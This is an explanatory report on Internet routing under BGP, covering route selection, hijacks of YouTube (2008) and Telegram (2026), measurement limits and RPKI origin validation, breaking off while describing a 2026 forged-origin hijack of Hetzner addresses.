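# Internet routing under BGP as a precedent for governing independently operated systems

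## How Internet routing works with no one in charge

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that different organisations own and run. Data usually has to cross several of them, so every network needs a way to learn which neighbour can deliver to which address. Since the late 1980s, networks have used the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) for this. Their routers, the machines that forward data from one link to the next, exchange short BGP messages about the addresses they can reach. Each network then uses the messages it has received to decide where to send its traffic.

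No central office computes the routes. The early Internet was more centralised, with other networks attached to a core. The first version of BGP, which dates from June 1989, allowed networks to connect as equals without a core, according to *A survey on securing inter-domain routing* (2021) from APNIC, the Internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. When the current version, BGP-4, came into use in 1993, a router with routes to the whole Internet held about 20,000 of them. On 20 June 2026 an automated weekly report on RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network operators, listed 1,058,575 routes and 78,756 networks. Those totals cover IPv4, the older of the two address formats in use, and come from one router in Japan; totals from a router elsewhere would differ slightly.

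### One announcement, three networks

Engineers call each of these networks an autonomous system (AS). *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), the current standard, defines an AS as a set of routers under a single technical administration. Under the standard, an AS can be as complicated internally as its operator likes, as long as other networks see one coherent routing plan. A campus, a company or a large Internet service provider can be an AS. Each AS has a number, such as Amazon's AS16509.

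Addresses come in blocks called prefixes. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, written as four numbers from 0 to 255. The prefix 192.0.2.0/24 fixes the first 24 bits and leaves the last 8 free, so it covers 2⁸ = 256 addresses, from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. Each additional fixed bit halves the block, so a larger number after the slash means a smaller block. A /25, for example, covers 128 addresses.

Suppose a university runs AS64496 and holds 192.0.2.0/24. (These numbers are reserved for use in examples.) It connects to a regional provider, AS64497, which connects to an international carrier, AS64498. The university's router sends the provider an announcement, a BGP message that lists 192.0.2.0/24 as reachable through AS64496. The message includes a list called the AS path, which so far contains only AS64496. The provider's router stores the route and, if it selects that route for use, adds AS64497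 to the front of the list and sends the message on to the carrier. The carrier's router does the same with its own number.

| Who announces to whom | Prefix | AS path |
|---|---|---|
| AS64496 to AS64497 | 192.0.2.0/24 | 64496 |
| AS64497 to AS64498 | 192.0.2.0/24 | 64497 64496 |
| AS64498 to its other neighbours | 192.0.2.0/24 | 64498 64497 64496 |

The last number on the right is the origin, the network that claims to hold the addresses. Data for the university travels the opposite way to the announcement, from the carrier to the provider to the campus. The list also prevents loops. If the carrier's announcement came back to AS64497, its router would discard the route because the path would already contain that number. If the university's line fails, the provider sends a withdrawal, and each network along the way either switches to another stored route or withdraws its own announcement.

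### How a router chooses

A well-connected network receives routes to the same address block from several neighbours and must pick one. Its routers first compare local preference, a number that the network's operator assigns to each route under its own policy, and choose the route with the highest number. They compare AS paths only if routes tie, taking the shortest, and apply further tie-breaks if the path lengths are also equal. So a carrier that prefers a certain neighbour will send traffic through it along a path of five networks even when another neighbour offers a path of two.

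Path length is also easy to manipulate, and operators do so openly. A network that wants less traffic on one of its links can list its own number several times in the routes it announces over that link, which makes the path look longer. One network in the June 2026 table had repeated its number 61 times.

All this applies to routes for exactly the same block. When two routes cover blocks of different sizes, one inside the other, the smaller block wins outright. Say that a router has learned these two:

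- 192.0.2.0/24 through AS64497
- 192.0.2.128/25 through AS64499

Data for 192.0.2.10 matches only the /24 and goes through AS64497. Data for 192.0.2.200 matches both routes, so the router uses the more specific one, the /25, and sends it through AS64499. BGP treats the two as routes to different destinations and doesn't compare them. Rekhter and his co-authors require a router that accepts both to keep both, or to merge them if they lead to the same next router. The router chooses between them only when a packet arrives, by looking for the closest match. If AS64499 withdraws its route, traffic for 192.0.2.200 falls back to the /24.

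The rule has a legitimate use: it lets a network steer part of its traffic along a separate link. But it also lets anyone who announces a smaller piece of a block draw the traffic for those addresses from every router that accepts the announcement, even if the route to the larger block has a higher local preference or a shorter path. The one practical limit is that operators seldom carry routes to blocks smaller than a /24. The June 2026 table held 669,023 routes to /24 blocks, 696 to /25 blocks and none to smaller blocks.

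### Customers, providers and peers

Networks set local preference mostly for financial reasons. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, describe the two main kinds of contract between networks. In the first, a customer pays a transit provider to carry its traffic to and from the rest of the Internet. In the second, two peers exchange traffic between their customers without charging each other. The same company is usually a customer in one contract and a provider in another, like the regional provider in the example.

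When an operator has several routes to a destination, it normally prefers one through a customer, which pays it for the traffic, then one through a peer, which charges nothing, and finally one through its own provider, which it has to pay. Operators set this order using local preference, a BGP setting that ranks routes.

The contracts also decide which routes a network passes on. Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2022), in *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages*, write the export convention down as exact rules:

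- A network may announce its own routes, and those it learned from its customers, to everyone.
- It may announce routes that it learned from a peer or a provider only to its customers.

If a university that buys service from two providers passed one provider's routes to the other, it would be offering to carry traffic between two large companies over its own lines while paying both of them. The second provider might well use those routes, because it would prefer routes from a customer. In *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks*, Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues (2016) call this mistake a route leak, meaning an announcement that travels beyond its intended scope. They say the preference for customer routes is why such leaks so often spread.

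If every network follows the convention, every route climbs from customer to provider any number of times, crosses at most one link between peers, and then only descends from provider to customer. Most networks never have to decide whether to pass on other networks' routes, because they are at the bottom of this hierarchy. Of the 78,756 networks in the June 2026 count, 67,641 appeared only as origins and passed on no one else's routes.

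BGP does not enforce any of this. The 2006 standard does not define customers or peers, and a router will announce whatever its configuration allows. Azimov and colleagues state the rules as obligations ("MUST NOT"), and their extension to BGP can enforce them between two neighbours, but only on connections where the operators have switched it on. They also acknowledge that "customer", "peer" and "provider" describe which routes may travel where, and need not match who pays whom. Some pairs of networks are peers for one set of addresses and customer and provider for another.

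### Who writes, who records, who decides

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open standards body, publishes the specification of BGP. The specification fixes the format of the messages and the steps by which a router handles them, but it leaves each network to make the most consequential decision, how strongly to prefer a route. Rekhter and colleagues write that this computation "is a local matter". *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 draft that would replace the standard of the same name, keeps this division. It separately defines import policy (which of a neighbour's routes a network will consider) and export policy (which routes it will announce), both as local. Gao and Rexford noted in 2001 that router vendors, rather than the standards documents, had defined the decision process and the languages in which operators write their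 policies.

Five regional Internet registries, including APNIC, hand out address blocks and AS numbers and publish records of who holds them. If two networks claim the same block, they can check the record to see which is entitled to it. But an ordinary BGP router does not check the record before it accepts a route. The June 2026 table contained 465 routes to addresses that no registry had allocated and 1,276 routes from AS numbers that no registry had registered. These are tiny shares of a million routes, so operators evidently respect the registries' records nearly all the time. Still, those routes reached a router in Japan because a chain of operators let them through.

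Each operator controls only its own routers. It can refuse a route, disconnect a neighbour that keeps sending bad ones, or switch to another provider. But neither an operator nor the IETF can order a distant network to withdraw a false announcement. "No owner" roughly means that networks share a protocol and a record of who holds which addresses, but no party can make a network act on either.

### Trust at second hand

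Each operator configures its router with the address and AS number of the neighbour it expects, and the router refuses a BGP connection that does not match. After that, the protocol itself does not check whether the information the neighbour sends is true. As APNIC puts it, the router "believes everything it is told without further qualification", unless its operator has written a filter to reject some of it. Operators agreed to this when the Internet was small and they largely trusted one another.

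APNIC likens the result to a hearsay network. The carrier, AS64498, has a contract with the regional provider but may never have heard of the university. It holds a route to 192.0.2.0/24 because the provider announced one, and the provider did so because it had accepted the university's claim. If the provider had also accepted a claim to the block from another customer, AS64511, which had no right to it, and had preferred that route, the carrier would have received the path "64497 64511" instead of "64497 64496". Both messages are well formed, and both come from a neighbour that the carrier has good reason to trust. This is transitive trust, in which a network that accepts a neighbour's claim also relies on everyone whose claims that neighbour accepted.

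The average AS path in the June 2026 table had 4.7 entries, but the operator receiving an announcement typically has a contract only with the nearest network. The operator also cannot compare the announcement with an original, because every network along the way is supposed to change it by adding a number. If a network shortens the path or invents an entry, the result looks just like ordinary processing. Even an accurate path shows only where the announcement went, and a network along it can still forward the data another way.

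A provider that carefully filters the routes its customers announce mostly protects other networks, and its own exposure depends on how carefully those networks filter their customers' routes. The rightful holder of an address block is even worse off, because a false route for the block can spread through connections between other networks. This happened to YouTube in 2008, when a false route took it offline. Operators can now check a route's origin against the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed certificates that tie address blocks to their holders, but RPKI is an addition to BGP and each operator decides whether to use it.

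Anyone designing rules for another system with many owners has reason to study Internet routing. It has run for more than three decades, largely in public view, and every repair has required persuading operators whom nobody could compel. AI agents are beginning to raise similar problems as open protocols connect agents that belong to different companies. These agents are systems built on an AI model that carry out tasks by calling tools and exchanging messages with other systems. A company's agent may act on a result from a supplier's agent, which may have relied on a service the company does not know exists. This resembles the carrier's reliance on the university, but the messages differ a good deal. A route is a claim in a fixed format about a block of addresses whose holder is on record, while much of what agents send one another cannot be checked against such a record.

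## Tracing how one false route spreads

No one keeps a complete log of a routing failure. Each operator knows only which routes its own routers received and chose. To learn what happened elsewhere, investigators depend on route collectors, machines that carry no traffic but hold BGP sessions with volunteer networks and store every route those networks announce to them. RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, runs a set of collectors called the Routing Information Service (RIS), and anyone can search its data.

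An investigator has four questions to answer. Who made the false claim? Who accepted it first? Why did other networks prefer it to the true route? And who could have stopped it? The AS path usually settles the first two. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reproduces a path that the registry's own network held on the evening of 24 February 2008, for a block of addresses belonging to YouTube:

`3333 12859 3491 17557`

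The number on the far right, AS17557, belongs to Pakistan Telecom, which was claiming YouTube's addresses as its own. AS3491, next to it, belongs to PCCW Global, the provider that accepted the claim and passed it on. AS3333 belongs to RIPE NCC.

A path can mislead about which network originated a route. *Estimating the Impact of BGP Prefix Hijacking* (Sermpezis, Kotronis and colleagues, 2021) describes hijackers who leave the rightful holder's network number at the right-hand end of the path and put their own beside it, pretending to be a neighbour, so that the origin looks correct. Neither of the two hijacks traced here used this method, which matters in arguments about motive.

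### Pakistan's block on YouTube, 2008

The Pakistani government had ordered the country's Internet providers to block YouTube. The site's domain name then resolved to only three addresses, ranging from 208.65.153.238 to 208.65.153.253. YouTube (AS36561) announced them as part of 208.65.152.0/22, a larger block of 1,024 addresses. At 18:47 UTC, Pakistan Telecom announced 208.65.153.0/24, the quarter of that block containing all three.

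Pakistan Telecom could have blocked YouTube without announcing a route. *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), a post written on the day of the incident on a Columbia University website, calls an access list the obvious method. The operator tells its routers to drop traffic for certain addresses, without changing routes in other networks. According to the post, Pakistan Telecom instead assigned YouTube's addresses to its own machines, and then made the serious mistake of announcing the route to the whole Internet.

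PCCW accepted the route from its customer, Pakistan Telecom, and passed it on. Martin Brown of Renesys, a company that monitored routing, argued in CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* that PCCW should have checked the route. Pakistan Telecom announced fewer than 1,000 prefixes, including those of its own customers, so PCCW could have kept a list of them and refused everything else.

Other networks then used the false route because it was the only /24 available. YouTube's own route was to the larger /22, so routers did not compare the two routes on local preference or path length. Even a network with a direct link to YouTube would have sent the traffic to Pakistan if it had accepted the /24.

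The false route spread quickly, though Brown calls the pattern fairly normal. In his data from about 170 networks, the route first appeared in Asia at 18:47:45. Nine networks carried it fifteen seconds later, 93 by 18:49:00, and 97 by 18:49:30, when the count stopped rising. RIPE NCC's collectors also recorded the widest spread within two minutes of the first announcement. No operator could have read an alarm, diagnosed the problem and telephoned PCCW in that time.

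### Why YouTube's answers worked only in part

YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. The sequence from then on, by RIPE NCC's timeline, was this:

| Time (UTC) | Network | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20:07 | YouTube | Announces 208.65.153.0/24, the same block as the false route |
| 20:18 | YouTube | Announces 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25 |
| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom, through PCCW | An extra 17557 appears in the path of the false route |
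| 21:01 | PCCW | Withdraws every route that Pakistan Telecom originated |

Once YouTube's /24 was circulating, routers had two routes to the same block and compared them in the usual order. A network kept the false route if it had learned it from a customer or over a shorter path. In CircleID's timeline, about forty of the 97 networks that had carried the false route dropped it in about a minute. YouTube had also sent the new route only to its transit providers at first, and its peers did not begin to receive it until 20:28.

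YouTube's two /25s together covered the whole /24, and any router that received them would send the traffic to YouTube. But most operators filtered them out because they were smaller than a /24. When RIPE NCC looked up the routes afterwards, 112 of the networks feeding its collectors had YouTube's /22, 105 had its /24, and only 21 had the /25 it checked.

The extra 17557 probably caused RIPE NCC's own network to switch to YouTube's route. The network had stayed with Pakistan Telecom for 45 minutes after YouTube announced its /24. Its shortest path to Pakistan Telecom, printed above, had four entries, and the repetition made it five. At 20:52 the network switched to `3333 3356 3549 36561`, which has four entries and ends at YouTube. This explanation is an inference, because path length only decides between routes that an operator ranks equally, but the timing fits it well.

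All of these moves shifted some networks but not others. PCCW removed the false route by withdrawing it two hours and fourteen minutes after it began, a decision it could have made at 18:47. (Brown wrote that PCCW disconnected Pakistan Telecom, but RIPE NCC found that the disconnection was incomplete, because routes from other Pakistani networks still came through.) YouTube held the addresses and had competent engineers, but it could only try to get networks, one at a time, to prefer its route to the false one.

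### India's block on Telegram, 2026

Eighteen years later, a very similar mistake spread much less widely. On 16 June 2026, the Indian government ordered the messaging app Telegram blocked until 22 June. Its examinations agency had complained that organised groups were using the app to cheat medical school candidates by selling them what they claimed were leaked exam papers. In *When Local Blocks Go Global*, Madory (2026) traced what followed using data from Kentik, a network-monitoring company where he directs Internet analysis.

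At 07:17 UTC the Indian carrier Reliance Communications (Rcom, AS18101) began announcing several of Telegram's address blocks to draw in their traffic and discard it. The routes spread beyond India, including one for 91.108.4.0/22, which normally only Telegram's AS62041 announces. Rcom's route for that block reached 1.6% of the networks that supply Kentik with routes. Madory thinks the number was probably so low because Telegram had published signed records naming the network entitled to announce its blocks, which let other networks recognise Rcom's route as false and drop it.

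Rcom's announcement also lacked the advantage that Pakistan Telecom's had, because Telegram was already announcing the same /22. A network that did not check the signed records still had two routes of equal size to compare, and it chose Rcom's only where local preference or a shorter path favoured it. *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101* (Bhatia, 2026) adds that networks with a direct connection to Telegram would normally have been unaffected. For networks that chose Rcom's route, all Telegram traffic went to India, where Rcom dropped it.

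Telegram then announced smaller pieces of its own blocks, as YouTube had done. Kentik's traffic data show that this worked for a while. At 16:14 UTC, nearly nine hours after the first announcement, Rcom began announcing the smaller pieces too, and traffic from abroad again went to India until those routes disappeared.

The countermeasure has a second weakness that 2008 did not expose. Announcing a smaller block gives the defender an advantage only until the other network does the same. A network that holds a /22 can split it into two /23s or four /24s, but most operators ignore anything smaller than a /24. Pakistan Telecom never matched YouTube's smaller blocks, but Rcom did match Telegram's, and routers were again comparing two routes for blocks of equal size.

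Rcom was the first operator that could have kept the disruption inside India, since other Indian networks enforced the same order without announcing a false route. *India blocked Telegram during exams* (Xynou and Filastò, 2026) examines tests that volunteers run from their own connections for OONI, a project that measures censorship. In those tests, Reliance Jio and two other providers answered look-ups of Telegram's website name with false addresses, while Tatanet and Vodafone Idea appeared to break off connections as the encryption was being set up. An operator can also drop traffic by address without changing anything in BGP. *Telegram BGP hijack due to weird blackholing config* (Bhatia, 2026) explains that the operator can add a blackhole route, an entry in its own routers that discards everything sent to a block of addresses, and still pass Telegram's genuine route to its customers.

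Madory writes that the incident would have stayed in India if three carriers next to Rcom, FLAG Telecom (AS15412), Bharti Airtel (AS9498) and Tata Communications (AS4755), had all rejected routes that conflicted with the signed records. He describes FLAG as Rcom's only transit provider. Bhatia blames FLAG and Tata, calls both of them upstreams, and doesn't mention Airtel. Hurricane Electric, a carrier that publishes data on how networks connect, lists all three as neighbours of Rcom's network, AS18101, which shows that the links exist but not who pays whom. Whether a carrier was Rcom's provider or its peer affects how much blame it deserves, since a peer should have passed Rcom's routes only to its own customers. On either account, the false route spread most widely through FLAG.

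Airtel (AS9498) had some warning. Vodafone Idea (AS55410) had earlier announced more than 31,000 routes, and the Internet Society's *A Major BGP Hijack by AS55410-Vodafone Idea Ltd* said that Airtel should easily have blocked them, since it knew which address blocks Vodafone Idea was entitled to announce. Checking Rcom's announcements against a similar list would have stopped the false route, with or without signed records.

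The end of the episode is harder to reconstruct than the beginning. At 20:17 UTC, Bhatia noticed that some of the false routes had disappeared from behind FLAG and could be seen only behind Tata, inside India, while others were still visible. He couldn't tell whether FLAG had started filtering or Rcom had stopped announcing, because a collector can record that a route disappeared but not why.

### Was it sabotage?

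In a post quoted in South First's *Telegram founder accuses Reliance of resorting to BGP hijacking* (2026), Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, accused "Reliance" of sabotaging access for millions of users outside India, including in the United Arab Emirates. He argued that it was deliberate because the company had ignored multiple reports and was partly owned by Meta, whose WhatsApp competes with Telegram.

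The second reason confuses two unrelated groups that use the Reliance name. The Indian Express' *‘Reliance sabotaging access’* reports that Meta holds 9.99% of Jio Platforms and 30% of an AI venture with Reliance Industries. But AS18101 belongs to Reliance Communications, which entered insolvency proceedings in 2019, according to ABP Live's *Pavel Durov Accuses Reliance Of 'BGP Hijacking' Telegram* (2026). Jio runs a different network, AS55836, and denied any part in the incident.

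Bhatia attributes the false route to a "fat finger mistake". He argues that anyone who wanted to cut Telegram off abroad would have kept Telegram's number as the origin and inserted Rcom's number, AS18101, beside it, because carriers that compare origins with the signed records would then have let the route through. Rcom instead put its own number at the end, where those carriers were bound to catch it. This is good evidence against a skilled saboteur, but weaker evidence against a clumsy one. Operators often keep a list of their own large blocks with a discard entry for each, marked so that the router announces them. Bhatia suggests that somebody at Rcom pasted Telegram's blocks into that list.

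However, a single mistake does not easily explain what happened at 16:14, when Rcom announced the same smaller blocks that Telegram had introduced to get its traffic back. Madory takes this as fairly clear proof of intent. But Rcom was under an order to keep its Indian users off Telegram. Once Telegram announced the smaller blocks, Rcom's own routers would have preferred those routes to Rcom's larger discard entries, and the domestic block would have begun to fail. Copying the smaller blocks would have restored it. The order is therefore enough to explain the second wave, and nothing in that wave shows that anyone wanted the routes to leave the country.

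Madory calls such cases "intentional, but also accidental" because the operator means to make the false claim but does not mean to export it. Pranesh Prakash, a technology-policy researcher who confirmed the hijack, took much the same view and disagreed with Durov. He called it a local block gone wrong, attributed it to incompetence, and said he had seen "zero evidence" of intent. The public evidence favors their view, but it does not settle Durov's other claim, that Reliance ignored reports. His post gives no times for those reports. If they reached Rcom before 16:14, the operator knew its routes were leaking when it announced more of them, and "accident" would understate its responsibility.

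Four days later Bhatia found other Indian networks, including Tata Teleservices and Lightstorm, announcing Telegram's addresses in the newer IPv6 format to their customers and smaller neighbours. He tested configurations in a lab and concluded that the networks had probably reused equipment settings meant for denial-of-service attacks. When an attacker floods an address with traffic, the network operator may sacrifice that address by announcing a blackhole route for it, so that neighbouring networks discard all traffic to it before the flood fills the link. The Indian networks were apparently treating Telegram's addresses as if they were their own addresses under attack. Bhatia thought this did little harm, but Lightstorm has customers in Nepal, which had not banned Telegram.

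### Other national blocks that escaped

The pattern recurs often enough for engineers to compare cases. During the coup in Myanmar in February 2021, a provider there announced one of Twitter's address blocks, 104.244.42.0/24, and leaked the route at an Internet exchange, a site where many networks interconnect. Twitter users around the region lost service. Twitter then published signed records for its routes. In 2022 a Russian provider leaked the same /24. The two leaks are about as close to a controlled experiment as routing history offers, though the comparison is still loose. Madory (2023), in *Iraq Blocks Telegram, Leaks Blackhole BGP Routes*, reports that the Russian route spread only slightly less than the one from Myanmar, and warns that the two started from different places on the Internet. A Twitter engineer told him that traffic dropped significantly less the second time, and credited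 the signed records. When a Brazilian provider later leaked a route meant to block the same service, by then called X, other networks filtered it almost completely.

The Iraqi leak of August 2023 was unusual because a false route spread worldwide without any reported outage outside Iraq. The government network that carries nearly all of the country's traffic (AS208293) began announcing a batch of Telegram's blocks, including 149.154.160.0/20 and, inside it, 149.154.160.0/22. The /22 barely spread because it competed with Telegram's own /22 and conflicted with a signed record. The /20 spread worldwide because nobody else was announcing a block of that size and no signed record covered it. Routers everywhere held this false route but sent Telegram's traffic by the genuine routes, which covered smaller blocks and so took precedence.

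### A share of observation points is not a share of users

A route that reached practically everyone did no reported harm abroad, while a route that reached 1.6% of Kentik's sources cut people off in several countries. Such percentages measure how widely a route spread, though readers of incident reports tend to take them for a measure of damage.

The 1.6% figure counts networks that supply data to one company, and it covers only one of several hijacked blocks. A small college and a national mobile operator each count as one network. RIPE NCC cautioned in 2008 that its collectors hold routing messages and cannot show how many sites lost their route to YouTube. Brown went further and estimated that the false route had reached a bit more than two-thirds of the Internet, though he admitted that the extent was hard to describe exactly. He did not explain how he derived that estimate from 97 networks.

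The observation points are also an unrepresentative sample of networks. To measure how much this matters, Sermpezis and colleagues simulated 1,000 hijacks in which the hijacker announces exactly the victim's block. They defined a hijack's impact as the fraction of all networks that send their traffic to the hijacker. Estimating that fraction from M randomly chosen networks would give a typical (root mean square) error of about 0.39/√M, or 2.6 percentage points for 228 networks. With the 228 networks that actually feed the public collectors, the error was 10 points. Adding more volunteers of the same kind barely helps. The 3,420 networks that host small testing devices for RIPE Atlas, another public measurement project, gave an error of 9 points, where a random sample of that size would give 0.7.

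The cause is where the volunteers are located. Suppose that a hijack captures half of all networks, but the victim is in a region with many observation points and the hijacker is in one with few. Most observation points are closer to the victim and keep the true route, so the measured share is well below half. *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023) notes that collectors and testing devices cluster in Europe and North America and are scarce in Africa, Asia and Oceania. It adds that networks in the well-covered regions are probably more likely to reject false origins than networks in general. If Kentik's sources are skewed the same way, both effects push the 1.6% below the true share, since Rcom's routes started in Asia and survived only among networks that did not reject them. The size of the undercount is unknown. The 10 points are an average over hijacks of all sizes,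 so they can't serve as a margin of error for a figure this small.

*Bias in Internet Measurement Platforms* (2023) reports that collectors also miss many links, especially at Internet exchanges and around the networks that deliver content for large websites. These direct connections would have shielded some of Telegram's users, so missing them could push the error in the opposite direction.

Collectors can still raise the alarm. A single observation point that receives a false route proves that the route exists, and simulations in *ARTEMIS* (2018), a paper on detecting and countering hijacks, suggest that the public collectors catch every hijack with a significant impact. Measuring the damage takes other evidence, and Sermpezis and colleagues propose that the victim send test messages from the hijacked block to machines in a few hundred randomly chosen networks and count the replies. A missing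 reply doesn't necessarily indicate a hijack, because some machines never answer. Even without a hijack, 12.8% of networks failed to reply when one machine was tested in each, compared with 2.1% when three were tested. The method fails if the hijacker reads the traffic and then forwards it, because every reply still arrives.

Traffic records come closest to measuring the effect on users. Kentik's records show that "a small portion" of Telegram's global traffic went to Rcom. Durov's figure of "millions of users" could also be true, because Telegram has more than 150 million users in India alone, and a small portion of a service that size can still be many people.

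## Checking who may announce a block of addresses

Signed records probably limited the Telegram hijack of June 2026. They are part of the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which lets a network that has never dealt with Telegram check whether the AS at the start of a path has permission to announce Telegram's addresses. Ten weeks later, an attacker used a route that passed the same check to hijack addresses belonging to the hosting company Hetzner and deliver malware.

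### From the registry to the router

The system works in four steps:

1. A regional Internet registry issues a certificate to an address holder. The certificate contains a public key and lists the address blocks and AS numbers that the holder has. The holder keeps the matching private key, which it needs to make signatures that the public key will confirm.
2. The holder signs a Route Origin Authorization (ROA). A ROA names one AS and one or more blocks that this AS may announce. For each block the holder can add a maximum length, which also lets the AS announce smaller pieces of the block, down to that size.
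3. The holder or its registry publishes the ROA in a public repository. Other networks regularly download the published records to a server called a cache, which checks each signature back to a registry's certificate.
4. The cache gives the network's routers a plain table. Each row holds an address, a prefix length, a maximum length and an AS number. The routers compare incoming announcements with these rows.

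Checking doesn't change BGP messages, so a network can start without asking its neighbours to change anything. The AS named in a ROA doesn't sign it, because the authority comes entirely from the address holder. The caches refresh at different times, so two networks may briefly disagree about the same route. Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, the standard for the fourth step, accept this as "the nature of distributed data with distributed caches".

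### Valid, invalid and not found

Engineers call the comparison route origin validation (ROV). It depends on two definitions. A row *covers* a route if the route's block is the same as the row's block or lies inside it. A row *matches* a route if it covers the route, the route's prefix length is no greater than the row's maximum length, and the origin (the rightmost number in the AS path) is the AS in the row. The router then gives the route one of three labels:

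- **Valid:** at least one row matches the route.
- **Invalid:** at least one row covers the route, but none matches it.
- **Not found:** no row covers the route.

An announcement needs to match only one ROA, so a holder can authorise two networks to announce the same block by signing two ROAs. A ROA for a small block does not cover a larger block around it, which is why Telegram's ROA for a /22 did not stop the false announcement of a /20 from Iraq in 2023.

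A route can be "not found" because it is false or because the rightful holder has never signed a ROA. The router cannot distinguish the two cases, so ROV does not protect addresses that have no ROA. An IETF document on validation concluded that nobody can reliably call such a route invalid while only some holders have published ROAs. An operator that rejected every "not found" route would cut its customers off from all the networks that had signed nothing. Many networks therefore still accept these routes, as LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, observes.

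Once a holder publishes a ROA for a block, every announcement inside that block becomes invalid unless it matches a ROA. This includes the holder's own announcements, so a careless ROA can take the holder offline.

Mohapatra and colleagues specify that a router must not exclude a route because of its label unless the operator has configured it to do so. An operator may reject invalid routes, or keep them and give them a lower local preference. Lowering the preference doesn't stop a hijack of a smaller block, because an invalid /24 with the lowest possible preference still draws traffic away from a valid /22.

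### YouTube's addresses under two settings

The ROA format dates from 2012, so YouTube could not have used it against Pakistan Telecom in 2008. But suppose YouTube had published a ROA allowing AS36561 to announce 208.65.152.0/22, with a maximum length of 22.

Pakistan Telecom's 208.65.153.0/24 lies inside that block, so the ROA covers it. The route's origin is AS17557 instead of AS36561, and its prefix length of 24 exceeds the ROA's maximum of 22. Either mismatch alone would make the route invalid. If PCCW, Pakistan Telecom's provider, had been rejecting invalid routes, it would have dropped this one.

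YouTube's own emergency /24 is also invalid because its prefix length exceeds 22, even though its origin is correct. This would hardly matter if every network rejected invalid routes, because they would also reject the false /24 and traffic would follow the /22.

Problems arise when only some networks reject invalid routes. *The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a group of networks near the hijacker that do not check routes and are separated from the victim by networks that do. The checking networks drop the victim's emergency route, so the group never receives it and keeps using the false one. A checking network's own traffic can also reach the hijacker if it sends data along the /22 to a neighbour that has accepted the false /24.

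Raising the maximum length to 24 makes YouTube's emergency /24 valid, while Pakistan Telecom's stays invalid because of its origin. For an accident like the one in 2008, the looser setting looks better in every respect.

The rule looks much weaker against someone who lies about the origin. Pakistan Telecom's router could have announced the /24 with the path `17557 36561`, as if YouTube had originated the route and Pakistan Telecom were passing it on. A router applying the rule would check the last number, find that the ROA allows AS36561 to announce a /24, and label the route valid.

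| Announcement | Origin in the path | Maximum length 22 | Maximum length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's /22 | 36561 | Valid | Valid |
| Pakistan Telecom's /24, as sent in 2008 | 17557 | Invalid | Invalid |
| YouTube's emergency /24 | 36561 | Invalid | Valid |
| YouTube's emergency /25s | 36561 | Invalid | Invalid |
| False /24 with path `17557 36561` | 36561 | Invalid | Valid |
| False /22 with path `17557 36561` | 36561 | Valid | Valid |

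No maximum length stops the forged /22 in the last row. But routers that receive it may also have YouTube's real /22 to choose from, and the forged path is one network longer than it would be if Pakistan Telecom claimed to be the origin. Until YouTube announces its own /24, routers have no other /24 to choose, so every router that accepts the forged one uses it for those addresses.

A "Valid" result means that the address holder has authorised AS36561 to originate this block. It does not show that the announcement came from AS36561 or passed through the networks listed, since any network can write any number in the path. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledged this limit in the standard, and advised readers to think of ROV "more as a protection against misconfiguration" than as security in the strong sense.

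It does seem to be good at that job. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026), a Russian news report, gives figures from the security vendor Curator for the third quarter of 2026. The number of networks committing hijacks fell 38.2% from a year earlier, while the number responsible for route leaks, which ROAs do not address, fell only 6.4%. Curator credits the spread of ROAs for the difference. The gap supports that somewhat, though other causes could have contributed.

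Gilad and colleagues recommend that holders publish minimal ROAs, which list only the blocks that a network actually announces. In June 2017, 12% of the prefixes in ROAs had a maximum length greater than their own length, and 84% of those, or about one in ten of all prefixes in ROAs, left unannounced pieces open to the forged-origin trick. A large hosting company's records still had the same weakness in August 2026.

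### The attack on Softaculous

Softaculous makes Virtualizor, a control panel that hosting companies use to create and manage virtual servers. Its update server and customer website had addresses in 162.55.80.0/24, part of a block belonging to Hetzner (AS24940). Hetzner normally announced only the much larger 162.55.0.0/16.

At 20:57 UTC on 28 August 2026, a route to the /24 appeared. The company's own account, Softaculous' *Security Incident* (2026), gives an example of its path:

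`20912 6204 62390 24940`

Hetzner's number is listed as the origin, but Hetzner had not announced the route. AS62390 belongs to another hosting company, NexonHost, and AS6204 to Zet.net, the transit provider that carried the route onward. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, thinks the route probably began at NexonHost, either because someone had broken into its systems or because a customer had exploited gaps in its security. Bhatia had pointed out in June that someone competent trying to sabotage Telegram would have forged the origin in this way.

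Softaculous reports the forged origin but does not mention RPKI, so the evidence for the ROA setting comes from public archives. Everywan's *The route hijack RPKI called valid* (2026), a post by a company that runs its own network, gives the history of Hetzner's ROA for the /16. The ROA named AS24940 and had a maximum length of 24 from at least 17 March 2021, the earliest date in the archive, until 1 September 2026. From 2 September the maximum length was 16. Madory's diagnosis is the same, and Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026) also notes that routers running the check labelled the route valid. According to Everywan, Hetzner had not publicly explained the change by 5 September.

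A /16 with a maximum length of 24 authorises 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 blocks. Hetzner was announcing one of them, according to Antonis Chariton (2026), an engineer who posted about the attack to RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list. An attacker could have announced any of the other 510 with a forged origin and met no competing route for that block.

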